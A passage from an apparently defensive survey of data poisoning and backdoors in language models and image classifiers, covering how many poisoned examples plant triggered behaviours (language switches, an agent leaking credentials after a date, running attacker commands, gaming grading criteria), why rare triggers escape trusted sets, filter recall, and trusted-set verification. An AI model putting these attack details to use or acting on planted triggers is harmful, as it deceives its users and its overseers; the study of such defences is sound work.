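By this formula, a success rate of 80 percent takes about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 34 in a dataset of 100,000. The researchers caution that other formulas could fit about as well. With GPT-3.5-turbo and the switch to German, the success rate passed 80 percent with 50 to 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000. The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, mattered more than the amount of clean data. Reducing it by a factor of 16 raised the number of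 poisoned examples needed from 20 to 90.

Further training on clean data weakened these backdoors at very different speeds. In Pythia, the switch to German faded slowly, at a rate that depended on how the poison had been spread across the batches. When all of Llama's poison came at the start of fine-tuning, 100,000 clean examples brought the success rate close to zero. For GPT-3.5-turbo, 100 German questions with English answers cut the success rate to below 30 percent, but those examples directly opposed the planted behavior, and a real defender wouldn't know what that behavior was.

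### Evidence for the share

Many poisoning studies report poison as a share of the data because they used one dataset of fixed size. For example, Rando and Tramèr's 5 percent for the full RLHF pipeline was also about 2,100 pairs, so their experiment can't show whether the share or the number mattered. The steep curve that Fu and colleagues fitted to brand mentions has the same limitation. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence in *Phantom Transfer*. They found that 2,000 poisoned examples in a dataset of 5,000 were as effective as 4,000 in 10,000, which is the same 40 percent share.

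*SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) varied the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately across 161 fine-tuning runs. The backdoor makes an agent, a model that can run commands, send out the user's credentials once the date reaches a chosen year. It never took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up nearly half the data, but commonly did with about 1,000 or more. Its success showed no steady trend with the poisoned share of the data.

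The attacker's aim may explain much of the disagreement. If a share ε of the data is poisoned, training minimizes

(1 − ε) · (average loss on clean data) + ε · (average loss on poisoned data)

When an attacker wants to change how the model answers ordinary prompts, as in the basic version of Phantom Transfer, the clean and poisoned examples push the same behavior in opposite directions, and the balance depends on ε. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) studies a case of this kind, in which corrupted text makes a model worse overall. In its pretraining runs, the damage grew roughly as a power of ε.

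Clean examples don't contain a rare trigger, so they do little to counteract what the model learns about it. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues, 2025) proves that a single poisoned example can be enough to plant a backdoor in simple models. If the clean data don't vary in the direction the attacker uses, the poisoned linear model behaves exactly like a clean one on clean inputs. However, the magnitude of the poisoned example has to grow with the dataset, and an attacker who writes text can't scale up an example so freely.

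The amount of poison an attack needs also depends on the training stage and the difficulty of the behavior. Souly and colleagues tested for gibberish directly after pretraining. Hu, Hu and colleagues (*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, 2026) planted a harder behavior, running an attacker's command on the user's machine, and tested for it after three further stages of clean training. In all five of their runs with 250 poisoned documents, the final success rate was zero. With 50,000 poisoned documents and a rare trigger, it was 0.6 percent for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, 20.8 percent at 1.7 billion and 0.8 percent at 4 billion. These were single runs, but neither the number of poisoned documents nor their share of the training data predicts that pattern.

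For a triggered backdoor planted during fine-tuning, the number of poisoned examples left behind looks like a safer guide than their share of the dataset. A defender who relies on dilution is assuming that the attacker chose a behavior that the clean data counteract.

### Clean data that strengthens a backdoor

Clean data can also make poison more effective. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) instructed Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue 5,000 lists of numbers, which contained no German, for a user named Michael. A fresh copy of the model fine-tuned on these lists alone never answered in German. They then added 100,000 lists that the model had written without the instruction, for users with other names or none. A copy trained on the mixture answered Michael in German 72 percent of the time and everyone else in English.

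Longer training doesn't explain the change, since the same number of updates on the 5,000 poisoned lists alone still produced no German. In a training set fixed at 30,000 lists, the rate was zero with no poison, 58.7 percent when 30 percent of the lists were poisoned, and zero again when all of them were. (A second set of runs averaged 36.7 percent at the same 30 percent share, so the height of the peak is uncertain.)

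The effect also occurs without hidden signals in numbers. Clarke and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 600 examples in which Michael is given obsolete bird names. Adding 20,000 examples with current names raised the share of answers to Michael in a 19th-century style from 8.1 to 71.9 percent, according to a language-model judge that the researchers found lenient. In another test, the poisoned examples showed a model gaming its grading criteria under a special instruction. After training on these examples alone, 6.7 percent of the model's answers under that instruction were misaligned. The share was 15.7 percent when clean examples made up 80 percent of the data.

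Their explanation is that every poisoned example contains both the task (continuing a list) and the trigger (the name), so either one could account for the German. Training favors small changes to the model, and linking German to the task takes a smaller change because the task affects far more of the input than a name does. The model then doesn't use German in ordinary conversation, where people don't ask for lists of numbers. Clean examples of the same task without German rule out that link and leave the trigger as the explanation.

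The researchers express this in a simple regression model. L is the fraction of the planted behavior that appears in ordinary conversation when the trigger is present, m is the number of poisoned examples and u the number of clean ones:

L = 1 / (1 + c/m + c/(a + q · u))

The constant a describes how hard it is for training to link the behavior to the task, and c describes how hard it is to link the behavior to the trigger. The value q, from 0 to 1, measures how closely the clean examples match the poisoned task. Clarke and colleagues set a to 50 and c to 1,500 for illustration. With 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones, L is 0.03. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises L to 0.76, while adding the same number of unrelated ones leaves it at 0.03. The experimental results are broadly consistent with this. Replacing the clean number lists with general instruction data produced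 no German, although general instruction data had a weak effect in the test with gamed criteria.

If a defender's trusted examples share the poisoned examples' task and format but lack the trigger, they are the kind that strengthened the backdoor. Adding them to a large corpus should usually matter little, because the corpus already holds plenty of similar clean data. The danger is greater if one source has supplied nearly everything on a topic. Suppose the seller of Tansley tea wrote all 5,000 examples about drinks, each with the trigger. Under the formula, adding 1,000 trusted examples about drinks would raise L from 0.03 to 0.37.

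It also limits what a defender can learn by judging examples one at a time. No reader could have found German in the number lists, and a trial run on the suspicious batch alone would have made it look safe. Such a trial must include clean examples of the same kind. Pallakonda and colleagues found a related benefit for the attacker. When clean examples at least equaled poisoned ones, 31 of 36 installed backdoors fired on at most 2 percent of prompts without the trigger, compared with only 7 of 27 when poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones.

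Filtering can still help. With 100,000 clean lists, Qwen3-8B began answering Michael in German at about 500 poisoned lists and never did so at 400. The experiments used two small language models, mostly trained through LoRA adapters (small sets of added weights), so it is unclear how common the effect is in full-scale alignment.

### What a filter has to achieve

Suppose a corpus of 1,000,000 examples contains 250 poisoned ones, and a filter has a recall of 95 percent and a false positive rate of 1 percent. It removes about 238 poisoned examples (0.95 × 250) and about 9,998 clean ones (0.01 × 999,750). About 12 poisoned examples remain, and only about 2 percent of the examples it removes are poisoned.

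Losing 1 percent of the clean data may be acceptable, but checking what the filter discarded is harder. Reading more than 10,000 discarded examples at a minute each would take one person about a month of full-time work. A random sample of 100 would be faster to read, but it has about a one in ten chance of containing no poison, and the defender might then conclude that the filter was removing only good data.

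If the attacker plants 1,000 examples instead, the same filter removes 950 of them and about 9,990 clean ones. Poison now makes up almost 9 percent of the discards, but 50 poisoned examples remain. To leave fewer than 100, recall must exceed 90 percent, compared with 60 percent when the attacker planted 250. In general, leaving fewer than t out of m poisoned examples requires recall above 1 − t/m, regardless of the false positive rate.

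The figure of 100 comes from the failed attack in Souly and colleagues' pretraining runs, and it isn't a safe level for other attacks. They tested no number between 100 and 250, and the charts published by the AI developer Anthropic, which took part in the study, show the backdoor emerging in the two largest models after only about 100 to 125 poisoned documents. In fine-tuning, fewer than 100 examples were enough for the switch to German. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) describes an attack that passed 90 percent success with 23 poisoned examples, 4.2 percent of a small dataset. At the other extreme is the 750 that Pallakonda and colleagues found. The recall a filter needs changes greatly with the threshold:

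| Poisoned examples planted | Recall to leave fewer than 23 | Recall to leave fewer than 100 | Recall to leave fewer than 750 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | above 90.8% | above 60% | no filter needed |
| 1,000 | above 97.7% | above 90% | above 25% |
| 10,000 | above 99.8% | above 99% | above 92.5% |

A defender doesn't know how many poisoned examples were planted or the threshold at which the attack works, which is a reason to aim for the left-hand column. Hu and colleagues likewise conclude that filters against small amounts of poison need near-perfect recall.

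Even the number of poisoned examples is an imprecise measure, because examples vary in length and may be repeated in training. The poisoned documents in the pretraining study averaged 1,680 tokens, and Anthropic notes that an attacker who can get only one page into the data could make that page longer. Developers also often train on the same alignment data several times. Clarke and colleagues got similar results from 50,000 poisoned lists seen once and 5,000 seen ten times, with the clean data scaled to match. If other attacks work the same way, 50 poisoned examples left in a corpus used for five passes could have the same effect as 250 seen once.

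The calculation also treats recall as a fixed property of the filter, but recall depends on the poison. Poisoned examples from the same attack tend to resemble each other, so a filter may catch nearly all of them or nearly none. A recall of 95 percent averaged over twenty known attacks could mean that the filter misses about 5 percent of each, or that it catches every example from nineteen attacks and none from the twentieth.

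## How large, how clean and how representative the trusted set must be

A filter's recall also depends on its trusted examples. The defender must decide how many to verify, how carefully to check each one, and which parts of the corpus to cover. Theorists studying how much verified points can add to a large, unreliable dataset have found that surprisingly few can be enough. However, their assumptions only partly fit alignment data, and their guarantees don't cover triggered backdoors.

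### What a few verified points can add

*Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) introduced the semi-verified model of learning. The learner has n data points. An unknown subset of αn points comes from the distribution of interest, p*, and the other (1 − α)n can be anything, including points an adversary chose after seeing the good ones. The learner also has k points known to come from p*. The goal is to estimate something about p*, such as its mean or the best parameters for a model, more accurately than the k points alone would allow.

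When α, the honest fraction of the data, is one half or less, the untrusted data may fit two answers equally well. Suppose half of all ratings for Tansley tea cluster around 2 out of 10 and the other half around 8. No algorithm can tell from these ratings which half is honest, but one can report both 2 and 8 as candidates. This is list-decodable learning, in which the algorithm returns a short list of answers and guarantees that at least one is accurate to within a stated error. A single verified rating would usually be enough to identify the right answer.

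An algorithm for either problem also gives one for the other. With a list of M candidates, a learner can expect to find the good one using a number of verified points proportional to log M. Conversely, if an algorithm needs k verified points and the learner has none, the learner can draw k points at random from the corpus, run the algorithm as if they were verified, and repeat. The results of all the runs form the list. All k points are honest with probability about α^k, so roughly (1/α)^k sets should include an entirely honest one. If α is 1/2 and k is 5, each set has a 1 in 32 chance of being entirely honest, and 95 sets include an honest one with 95 percent probability.

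Charikar and colleagues assume that at least a fraction α of the untrusted corpus is uncorrupted. If every untrusted point could be arbitrary, an adversary could fill the corpus with data that convincingly imitates some other distribution, and the learner would do best to ignore the corpus and use only the k verified points.

Their main theorem covers losses that are convex in the model's parameters, which means roughly that the loss surface is a single bowl. Let r be the radius of the region that contains all the parameters under consideration, and let S measure how much the gradients of the honest examples vary in their most variable direction. Using only the untrusted data, the algorithm narrows the region to a small ellipse. Somewhere in that ellipse is a set of parameters whose average loss on p* exceeds the lowest possible by at most a constant times

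S · r / √α

The algorithm finds the ellipse by giving each data point its own parameters and forcing all those parameters to stay close together. A bad point can affect the good ones only by distorting the shape of the ellipse. The algorithm removes points that distort it a lot, because they stand out as outliers, and the points that distort it only a little do little harm.

For certain linear models, one verified point is then enough to choose good parameters from the ellipse with high probability. To estimate a mean, the algorithm can return a list of roughly 1/α candidates, where α is the fraction of the data that is honest. The best candidate is within a constant times σ√(log(2/α)/α) of the true mean, where σ bounds the spread of the honest data in any direction. If at least 51 percent of the data are honest, the list needs only one candidate.

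Language models don't have convex losses, so these guarantees don't apply to them directly. The bound can be uninformative even for a linear classifier. In an example from Charikar and colleagues, it is of order 1/√α, while a model that ignores its input already achieves a loss of log 2, or about 0.69. Their theory is also most useful when most of the data are bad. An alignment corpus may be 99.9 percent honest, but the guaranteed error in estimating a mean stays around σ however close α comes to 1. Earlier methods fail when half the data are bad, but their errors shrink to zero as the data become cleaner.

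Honest contributors can be a tiny minority if each one supplies enough answers, as Meister and Valiant (2017), in *A Data Prism*, showed. They consider n yes-or-no questions and a crowd of evaluators who each answer r of them, chosen at random. A share α of the evaluators is honest and gets each answer wrong with probability p, while the rest may collude. The learner also has the true answers to a fixed number of random questions, which doesn't grow with n. From these it can recover nearly all the other answers if

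α > 1 / (2 − 2p)^r

If honest evaluators each answer ten questions without a mistake, they only need to make up more than 1 in 1,024 of the crowd. If they get 10 percent of answers wrong, the threshold rises to about 1 in 357.

This is because any r questions have 2^r possible patterns of answers. Above the threshold, honest evaluators alone bring the correct pattern's share above 1/2^r, so some other pattern must have a share below 1/2^r, and the learner can rule it out. After many exclusions, only a limited number of substantially different answer sheets remain, and the learner uses the verified answers to choose among them. At the threshold, dishonest evaluators can make all patterns equally common, which leaves no information in the dataset.

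The method needs more than n^r evaluators. For 1,000 questions and only three answers each, that is more than a billion people. A preference dataset with one or two labels per pair falls far short of this. The result does show that whoever verifies a trusted set of preferences helps decide whose preferences count as correct. Meister and Valiant describe a market researcher who hires a few students to rate products and uses their ratings to extract the preferences of all students from a mixed dataset. If the researcher hired a few retired people instead, the same dataset would yield a different result.

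Alignment data often come in batches from known sources, and Konstantinov and Lampert (2019), in *Robust Learning from Untrusted Sources*, showed how to use a small reference set to decide how far to trust each source. They give source i a weight wᵢ, with all weights adding up to 1, and choose the weights that minimize

Σ wᵢ dᵢ + λ √(Σ wᵢ² / nᵢ)

Here nᵢ is the number of examples from source i, and dᵢ is the source's discrepancy from the reference set, which is the largest difference in average loss between the two datasets for any model under consideration. The first term favors sources that resemble the reference set, the second favors spreading the weight over many examples, and λ sets the balance between them.

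In one experiment, a classifier learned to predict whether product reviews were positive from 100 trusted reviews of one product and 100 reviews of each of 956 others. The error rate was 28.9 percent with the method's weights, 30.1 percent with the trusted reviews alone and 31.2 percent with all reviews weighted equally. The gain is small but consistent. In tests on images, the labels were shuffled or the pictures damaged in some or all of the 59 outside sources. Even when all 59 were corrupted, the method did about as well as training on the trusted set alone.

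Those corruptions were crude and affected a whole source. If only a share ε of a source is poisoned and the rest matches the reference distribution, a model's error rates on the two can differ by at most ε. With 0.5 percent poison, the difference is at most half a percentage point. An error rate measured on 100 reference examples has a standard error of up to 5 points, so the comparison would not distinguish the poisoned source from a clean one.

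### How many examples it takes to compare models

Suppose a defender has trained 10 candidate models, perhaps with 10 different filter settings, and wants to choose one using the trusted set. Each model either passes or fails on each trusted example, and its error rate is the share it fails. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the rate measured on k randomly drawn examples is likely to be from the true rate:

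P(|measured − true| ≥ γ) ≤ 2 · e^(−2kγ²)

With M models, the chance that at least one measurement is off by γ or more is at most M times as large. Setting that chance to δ and solving for k gives

k = ln(2M/δ) / (2γ²)

Suppose the defender has 10 models and wants a margin of 5 percentage points with 95 percent confidence. Then M is 10, and γ and δ are both 0.05. The numerator is ln 400, or 5.99, and the denominator is 0.005, so the defender needs about 1,200 examples. Reading them at a minute each takes about 20 hours. Meister and Valiant use similar reasoning in one of their proofs to choose among the answer sheets.

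| Candidate models | Margin of 10 points | Margin of 5 points | Margin of 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 300 | 1,200 | 30,000 |
| 100 | 415 | 1,660 | 41,500 |
| 1,000 | 530 | 2,120 | 53,000 |

The formula doesn't depend on the size of the corpus. Adding candidates requires few extra examples, because k grows only with the logarithm of M, but a margin five times smaller requires 25 times as many. If the defender picks the model with the lowest measured error rate at a margin of 5 points, that model's true error rate could still be up to 10 points above the best candidate's, since its own measured rate may be 5 points too low and the best candidate's 5 points too high. When errors are rare, Hoeffding's inequality calls for more examples than necessary. A model that fails none of 300 random examples has, with 95 percent confidence, a true error rate below 1 percent.

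The calculation assumes that the trusted examples are a random sample of the prompts that matter, and that the defender chose the candidates before looking at the results. It is no longer reliable if the defender trains on the same examples or keeps adjusting a filter until the score improves.

Defenses that use trusted examples to detect or remove poison vary widely in how many they need. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) lists image-classification defenses that assume 100 verified examples, others that assume 1,000, and one, De-Pois, that assumes a fifth of the training data, or 10,000 images in a dataset of 50,000. De-Pois's accuracy falls from about 0.9 to 0.7 as the verified share shrinks toward 0.5 percent. The detector in *BaDExpert* (2023) mostly beat two rivals when all three had 200 to 2,000 clean images, but with only 100 it fell behind one of them on a trigger blended across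 the whole picture. Tracing poison by its influence can work with as few as 50 validation examples, though a mismatched set does worse.

### Triggers that no trusted example contains

More examples don't help against a trigger that appears in none of them. Let f be a clean model, and let t be a trigger that is absent from all k trusted prompts. Define a second model g that behaves exactly like f on every prompt without t and does what the attacker wants on every prompt with t. Then g(xᵢ) = f(xᵢ) for every trusted prompt xᵢ, so the two models have the same loss on each trusted example and the same average loss over all k.

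The argument holds for any k and for any loss that depends only on the model's outputs for trusted examples. It also covers preference pairs, because each response has the same probability under f as under g. A defender who compares the two models on trusted examples will find no difference, whether there are 1,200 examples or a million.

The theorems above don't help either. They guarantee a low average loss on p*, and if p* almost never produces a prompt with the trigger, g meets the guarantee as easily as f does.

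A random sample is unlikely to contain a rare trigger. If one prompt in 100,000 includes the words "on a rainy morning", a set of 1,200 has about a 1.2 percent chance of including one. Even then, a single failure would raise the measured error rate by only 0.08 percentage points, far less than the 5-point margin, so the defender would find the problem only by noticing that particular answer.

A real network might not implement g perfectly, and training it on poisoned data could slightly change its ordinary answers. But it can imitate g very well. Souly and colleagues found that their backdoored Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct stayed highly accurate on clean prompts and on prompts containing something close to the trigger. Other backdoors are less precise, and a varied trusted set might catch some of them. In one experiment described earlier, a backdoor tied to two particular years also worked for the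 next two.

The proof covers only outputs on trusted examples. The poisoned examples in the corpus contain the trigger, and two models with the same outputs may differ in their internal representations or gradients. Filters and influence methods use this additional information.

### How one bad example can spoil a trusted set

The discussion so far has assumed that the trusted set is perfectly clean. *META-SIFT* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2022) tested how contamination in that set affects five image-classification defenses. The frequency detector flags images that appear poisoned, and MNTD classifies trained networks as backdoored or clean. Neural Cleanse and I-BAU reconstruct a likely trigger and train the model to ignore it, while MW-Net learns how much weight to give each training example.

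| Defense | Trusted set | Measure | Result with a clean set | Poisoned examples added | Result after contamination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency detector | 100 | Poison caught | 99.95% | 1 | 3.11% |
| MNTD | 1,000 | Detection score (50% is chance) | 99.92% | 10 | 62.78% |
| I-BAU | 1,000 | Attack success rate | 12.58% | 8 | 81.82% |
| Neural Cleanse | 1,000 | Attack success rate | 18.83% | 30 | 62.67% |
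| MW-Net | 100 | Model accuracy | 91.18% | 20 | 81.84% |

The paper's abstract says all five defenses deteriorate dramatically when less than 1 percent of the trusted set is poisoned. Strictly, that is true only of I-BAU, whose set was 0.8 percent poison. The figure was 1 percent for the frequency detector and MNTD, 3 percent for Neural Cleanse, and 20 percent for MW-Net. Even at 20 percent, MW-Net did much better than no defense, which gave an accuracy of 70 percent. Still, a single poisoned image among 100 made an almost perfect detector worse than guessing.

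Even in a large trusted set, one or two poisoned examples can undermine the defense. *GARD* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) repairs models that match images with text by training them on 20,000 clean images. It perturbs each image to push the model's internal representation as far as possible from the original, then trains the model to bring it back. One poisoned image among the 20,000 raised the attack success rate from 0.82 to 19.03 percent, and two raised it to 68.68 percent. This is probably because the method treats every trusted image as a correct reference, so training on a poisoned one reinforces the link between the trigger and the attacker's target.

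Other defenses lose less accuracy when the trusted set is contaminated. The detector in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) had an AUROC (a detection score where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) of 0.984 with a clean trusted set, 0.979 when 1 percent of the set carried the same trigger as the attack, and 0.931 at 5 percent. Contamination with a different trigger made almost no difference. These results come from one attack on one image dataset, and another variant of the detector fell further, from 0.997 to 0.878. But they suggest that how clean the trusted set must be depends on the method. A method that trains on the trusted examples, or treats any input that resembles one of them as clean, needs a cleaner set than a method that compares each input with many of them.

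### What human inspection misses

Zeng and colleagues also tested whether people can verify examples reliably. They recruited 48 experts from three data-labeling companies and prepared 16 datasets of 1,000 small images, poisoning 10 percent of each dataset with a different attack. Three experts inspected each dataset. They caught about 92 percent of the poisoned images when the attack had changed only the labels, and about 89 percent when it had changed both the labels and the images. They also flagged about 9 percent of the clean images.

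Five of the attacks altered the images slightly and left the labels correct. The 15 people who inspected those datasets missed more than 86 percent of the poison. Flagging 10 percent of the images at random would have missed about 90 percent, so careful inspection did little better than chance.

Words can't be changed as invisibly as pixels, so the figure may not apply to text. But a reader would find just as little evidence of poisoning in the clean-label attack that promotes Tansley tea, because each pair has two harmless answers and a sensible label.

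If the defender draws the trusted set from the corpus, how clean it is depends on how much poison inspectors miss. Suppose 0.1 percent of the corpus is poisoned and the defender verifies 1,200 random examples. On average, 1.2 of them are poisoned. If inspectors miss 10 percent of the poison, the chance that at least one poisoned example gets into the trusted set is 11 percent. If they miss 86 percent, the chance is 64 percent. A larger sample makes contamination more likely, so a defender using a method that is sensitive to contamination may be better off with fewer examples.

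### Extracting a clean set automatically

Since neither people nor existing software could reliably pick out clean images, Zeng and colleagues developed Meta-Sift, which relies on the idea that a model trained only on clean data will do badly on poisoned data. It searches for the split of the dataset where a model trained on one part has the highest loss on the other. If most of the data are clean, the training part should be the clean one.

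Trying every split is impossible, so they give each example a weight vᵢ between 0 and 1 and solve two linked problems:

choose v to maximize Σ (1 − vᵢ) · L(θ(v), zᵢ)

where θ(v) minimizes Σ vᵢ · L(θ, zᵢ)

The lower line trains a model θ on the examples with high weights. The upper line adjusts the weights so that this model does as badly as possible on the rest. To save time, a small network calculates each weight from the example's loss. All weights start near 1 and training stops early, so most examples keep high weights. Zeng and colleagues repeat the process several times, scoring randomly cropped, rotated and blurred copies of the images. They then average each image's weights and keep the images with the highest averages in each class.

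On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 50,000 small pictures, the 1,000 images that Meta-Sift selected were entirely clean under all 12 attacks tested. The five older methods tested for comparison often did worse than random selection. Defenses worked about as well with Meta-Sift's images as with a set known to be clean, and some worked slightly better. Two attempts to hide the poison from Meta-Sift also failed. But the selection stays clean only if it is small. On a dataset of traffic signs, poisoned images from attacks that left labels correct began to enter the selection when it grew beyond about 2,000 images, or 5 percent of the data.

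Later tests were less favorable, though they used the method in ways it wasn't designed for. *Secure Transfer Learning* (2025) applied it to models built on a fixed, pretrained network, where only the last layers learn from the new data. Poisoned images got into the selection even with simple backdoors. In this setting, the model's representations of poisoned and clean examples are much more alike. The result is a warning for alignment, which also starts from a pretrained model, although developers usually train more than the last layers. The study's own method keeps images that belong to the largest cluster in every layer and have the same neighbors throughout. Its selections contained no poisoned images in 212 of 225 cases.

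Han and colleagues used Meta-Sift in reverse, discarding the 1,000 images it ranked lowest. On average, these included at most 105 of the 500 poisoned images, a recall of 21 percent. A method that can find 1,000 safe images among 50,000 can therefore still miss most of the poisoned ones. *Backdoor Secrets Unveiled* (2024) points out that using the method this way also requires the defender to know the share of poison or guess a cutoff.

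Automatic selection can produce a much larger trusted set than verification by hand. *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* (2025) extracted clean images from the full poisoned dataset and passed them to existing defenses that require clean data. The defenses succeeded in 35 cases with these images, compared with 23 when they received a genuinely clean 5 percent of the training data.

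All of these methods were tested on image classifiers, and they assume that poison is unusual in a way a model can measure, which may not be true of a clean-label attack on preference data. The methods also tend to select typical examples, so a filter that relies on their selection might flag legitimate but unusual ones. For alignment data, it seems safer to have people verify the candidates that these methods select.

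### Which examples to verify, and who should do it

A random sample is the natural starting point because the size calculation depends on it. If defenders instead verify the examples that a model finds most uncertain, because these seem the most informative, an attacker can exploit that choice. *Selection-Based Vulnerabilities* (2025) examined active learning, in which a model chooses the examples that people should label next. In one setting with 0.5 percent poison, the selection rate for poisoned images was 80.8 percent when the model chose by uncertainty and 1.2 percent when the choice was random. Choosing by uncertainty therefore helps if the verifiers can recognize the poison, but otherwise it fills the trusted set with poison. A defender could do both by keeping a random sample for measurement and putting targeted finds in a separate collection.

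Random sampling covers small tasks poorly. If a task makes up 0.1 percent of the corpus, the defender needs about 3,000 random examples for a 95 percent chance of including one from that task. The defender can instead take a fixed number of examples from every task and language, then weight the results by each group's real share of the corpus when estimating overall performance. Han and colleagues found that balanced coverage of the classes mattered more than the number of clean examples.

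Coverage by language matters for security as well as fairness, because attackers have used a change of language as a trigger, and an all-English trusted set could never reveal such a backdoor. But covering 40 tasks in 10 languages with 30 examples for each combination takes 12,000 examples. By Hoeffding's inequality, an error rate measured on 30 examples has a margin of about 25 points, so 30 examples are enough to notice a gross failure in one combination but too few to compare models on it.

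The verifiers should be independent of the people who supplied the data, and it helps to have two of them check each example separately. If their mistakes are unrelated, 1 percent of the poison gets past both when each misses 10 percent, and about 74 percent gets past when each misses 86 percent. In practice, both verifiers are likely to miss the same well-made poisoned examples, so the real figures would be higher.

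When poison looks normal, knowing where an example came from is more useful than rereading it. The defender can have trusted staff write new examples, which removes the need to spot poison in them, although they may differ from the corpus in style and topic. *BaDExpert* suggests using part of the test set that developers normally keep to validate a model. This takes little extra work, but if the test set came from the same untrusted contributors as the training data, it needs the same checks. *Backdoor Secrets Unveiled* notes that some organizations can't or won't collect clean data, for example when their material comes from crowdsourced video.

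It also makes sense to keep part of the set secret. An attacker who has seen the trusted examples can write poison that resembles them, and a defender who repeatedly adjusts a filter on the same examples will overestimate how well it works. If the defender builds filters with one part and saves the other for a final comparison, the second part must still be large enough, with about 1,200 examples to compare 10 models. But an attacker with a rare trigger doesn't need to see the set, because they can guess that the trigger isn't in it.

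Finally, verification sometimes turns up poisoned examples, which are worth keeping because clean examples show only what is normal. A filter based on clean examples alone has to treat everything unusual as suspect. Han and colleagues included two confirmed poisoned images in a verified set of 22, and their filter caught most of the remaining poison from three attacks. However, the confirmed images came from the same attack as the rest, and two examples of one attack may not help detect another. The defender also has to label them clearly and keep them apart from the clean examples, given what a single misfiled image did to the frequency detector. If the verifiers can work out the trigger, they can write new prompts that contain it, with good responses, so that the trusted set covers that trigger, though not any others.

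## Filtering the corpus by comparison with trusted examples

The simplest use of a trusted set is to remove corpus examples that don't resemble it. The defender converts every example into a list of numbers, calculates how far each corpus example is from the trusted ones, removes those beyond a cutoff, and trains on the rest. This works only if the poison differs from the trusted examples in a way that the numbers reflect.

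The defender can also use the trusted set to choose the cutoff. Suppose the defender has 1,200 trusted examples and measures the distance from each one to its nearest neighbor among the other 1,199. If 12 of these distances exceed some value, using that value as the cutoff should wrongly flag about 1 percent of the clean examples in the corpus, provided the trusted set is representative. The defender can't estimate recall this way, because the trusted set contains no poisoned examples.

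### What to measure

Comparing word counts takes the least compute. Suppose Tansley tea appears in 500 of 100,000 pairs. If it were equally common in the trusted set, 1,200 trusted pairs would contain about six mentions, and the chance of finding none would be about 0.25 percent, so its absence is suspicious. But if 2,000 other phrases are equally common in the corpus, about five of them will also be missing by chance, so someone has to review the missing phrases. Counting also fails when the trigger has no fixed wording, as with the angry sentences described earlier.

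Some filters score each example by a single number, such as its perplexity or its loss, and flag high values as suspicious. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) tested both on poison hidden in training data advertised as improving benchmark scores. With a false positive rate of 5 percent, the perplexity filter found 2.8 percent of the poison among exam questions and none of the poison with a trigger based on meaning. The poisoned text had lower perplexity than the clean text. After two passes of fine-tuning, the poison also had lower losses than the clean examples. The loss filter's AUROC was between 0 and 0.03 on three datasets, which means it almost always ranked clean examples as more suspicious than poisoned ones. A filter that flagged losses above or below the range found in trusted examples might have done well.

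In *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025), where the poison consisted of refusals, removing the half of the data with the highest loss removed 48 percent of the poison, about what random removal would achieve. The paper suggests this is because an aligned model can already refuse, so the poisoned examples are no harder for it to learn than the rest.

A defender can compare texts using embeddings, which are vectors from a separate model that places texts with similar meanings close together. Embeddings mostly capture topic and style. A defender can also use activations, the internal values of a model trained on the corpus. Activations may reveal a trigger that the model has learned to respond to, but the defender must first train a model on the poisoned data to get them. *ASSET* (Pan, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) also found that activations are less informative in fine-tuned models than in models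 trained from scratch.

How much poison a filter catches also depends on which part of each example it examines. Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, planted 100 poisoned demonstrations among 5,040 clean ones about mathematics. Each poisoned demonstration asked for a question on some topic and gave a question as the response, which taught the model to leak questions that other users had contributed. The best of three anomaly detectors caught 38.8 percent of the poison when it examined only the responses, 14.3 percent with the whole demonstration, and none with only the prompts. This may be because a question is an unusual response in a dataset full of solutions, while a request for a question is an ordinary prompt.

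### Similarity to confirmed poison

SAGE, Han and colleagues' method from the previous section, compares each example with confirmed poison as well as clean examples. It first uses a network to turn each image into 256 numbers. Han and colleagues trained this network on CIFAR-100, a set of images in 100 classes that doesn't overlap with the datasets they wanted to clean. In each training step, the network predicted the labels of some images from their similarity to reference images with known labels, which taught it to give similar numbers to images of the same class.

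To look for poison, they froze the network and replaced the references with the verified set. Each verified image j has a value gⱼ, which is 1 if the image is poisoned and 0 if it is clean. The score of an unverified image x is

score(x) = Σⱼ gⱼ · e^(τ · sim(x, xⱼ)) / Σⱼ e^(τ · sim(x, xⱼ))

Here sim is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way, and the scale τ controls how much extra weight the closest matches get. The score is the weighted share of verified images that are poisoned, and the filter removes x if the score is at least 0.5.

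Suppose τ is 10, and x has a similarity of 0.9 to one confirmed poisoned image and 0.6 to each of two clean ones. The poisoned image gets a weight of e⁹, or about 8,103, and the clean ones get e⁶, or about 403 each. The score is 8,103 / (8,103 + 807), or about 0.91, so the filter removes x.

With 20 clean images at the same similarity, the score would be only 0.50, right at the cutoff, so the outcome would depend on the scale. Han and colleagues learn the scale during training and report values of about 13 in one comparison and 3.5 in another. These would give scores of 0.71 and 0.13.

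SAGE can't work from a purely clean trusted set, because if no verified image is poisoned, every gⱼ is 0 and so is every score. The researchers used 22 verified images from CIFAR-10: two clean ones from each of the ten classes and two poisoned ones. Assembling such a set means inspecting many more than 22 images. If 1 percent of the corpus is poisoned, an inspector who recognizes all poison has to examine about 200 random images to find two poisoned ones. An inspector who misses 86 percent of it, as in the experiment by Zeng and colleagues, has to examine about 1,400.

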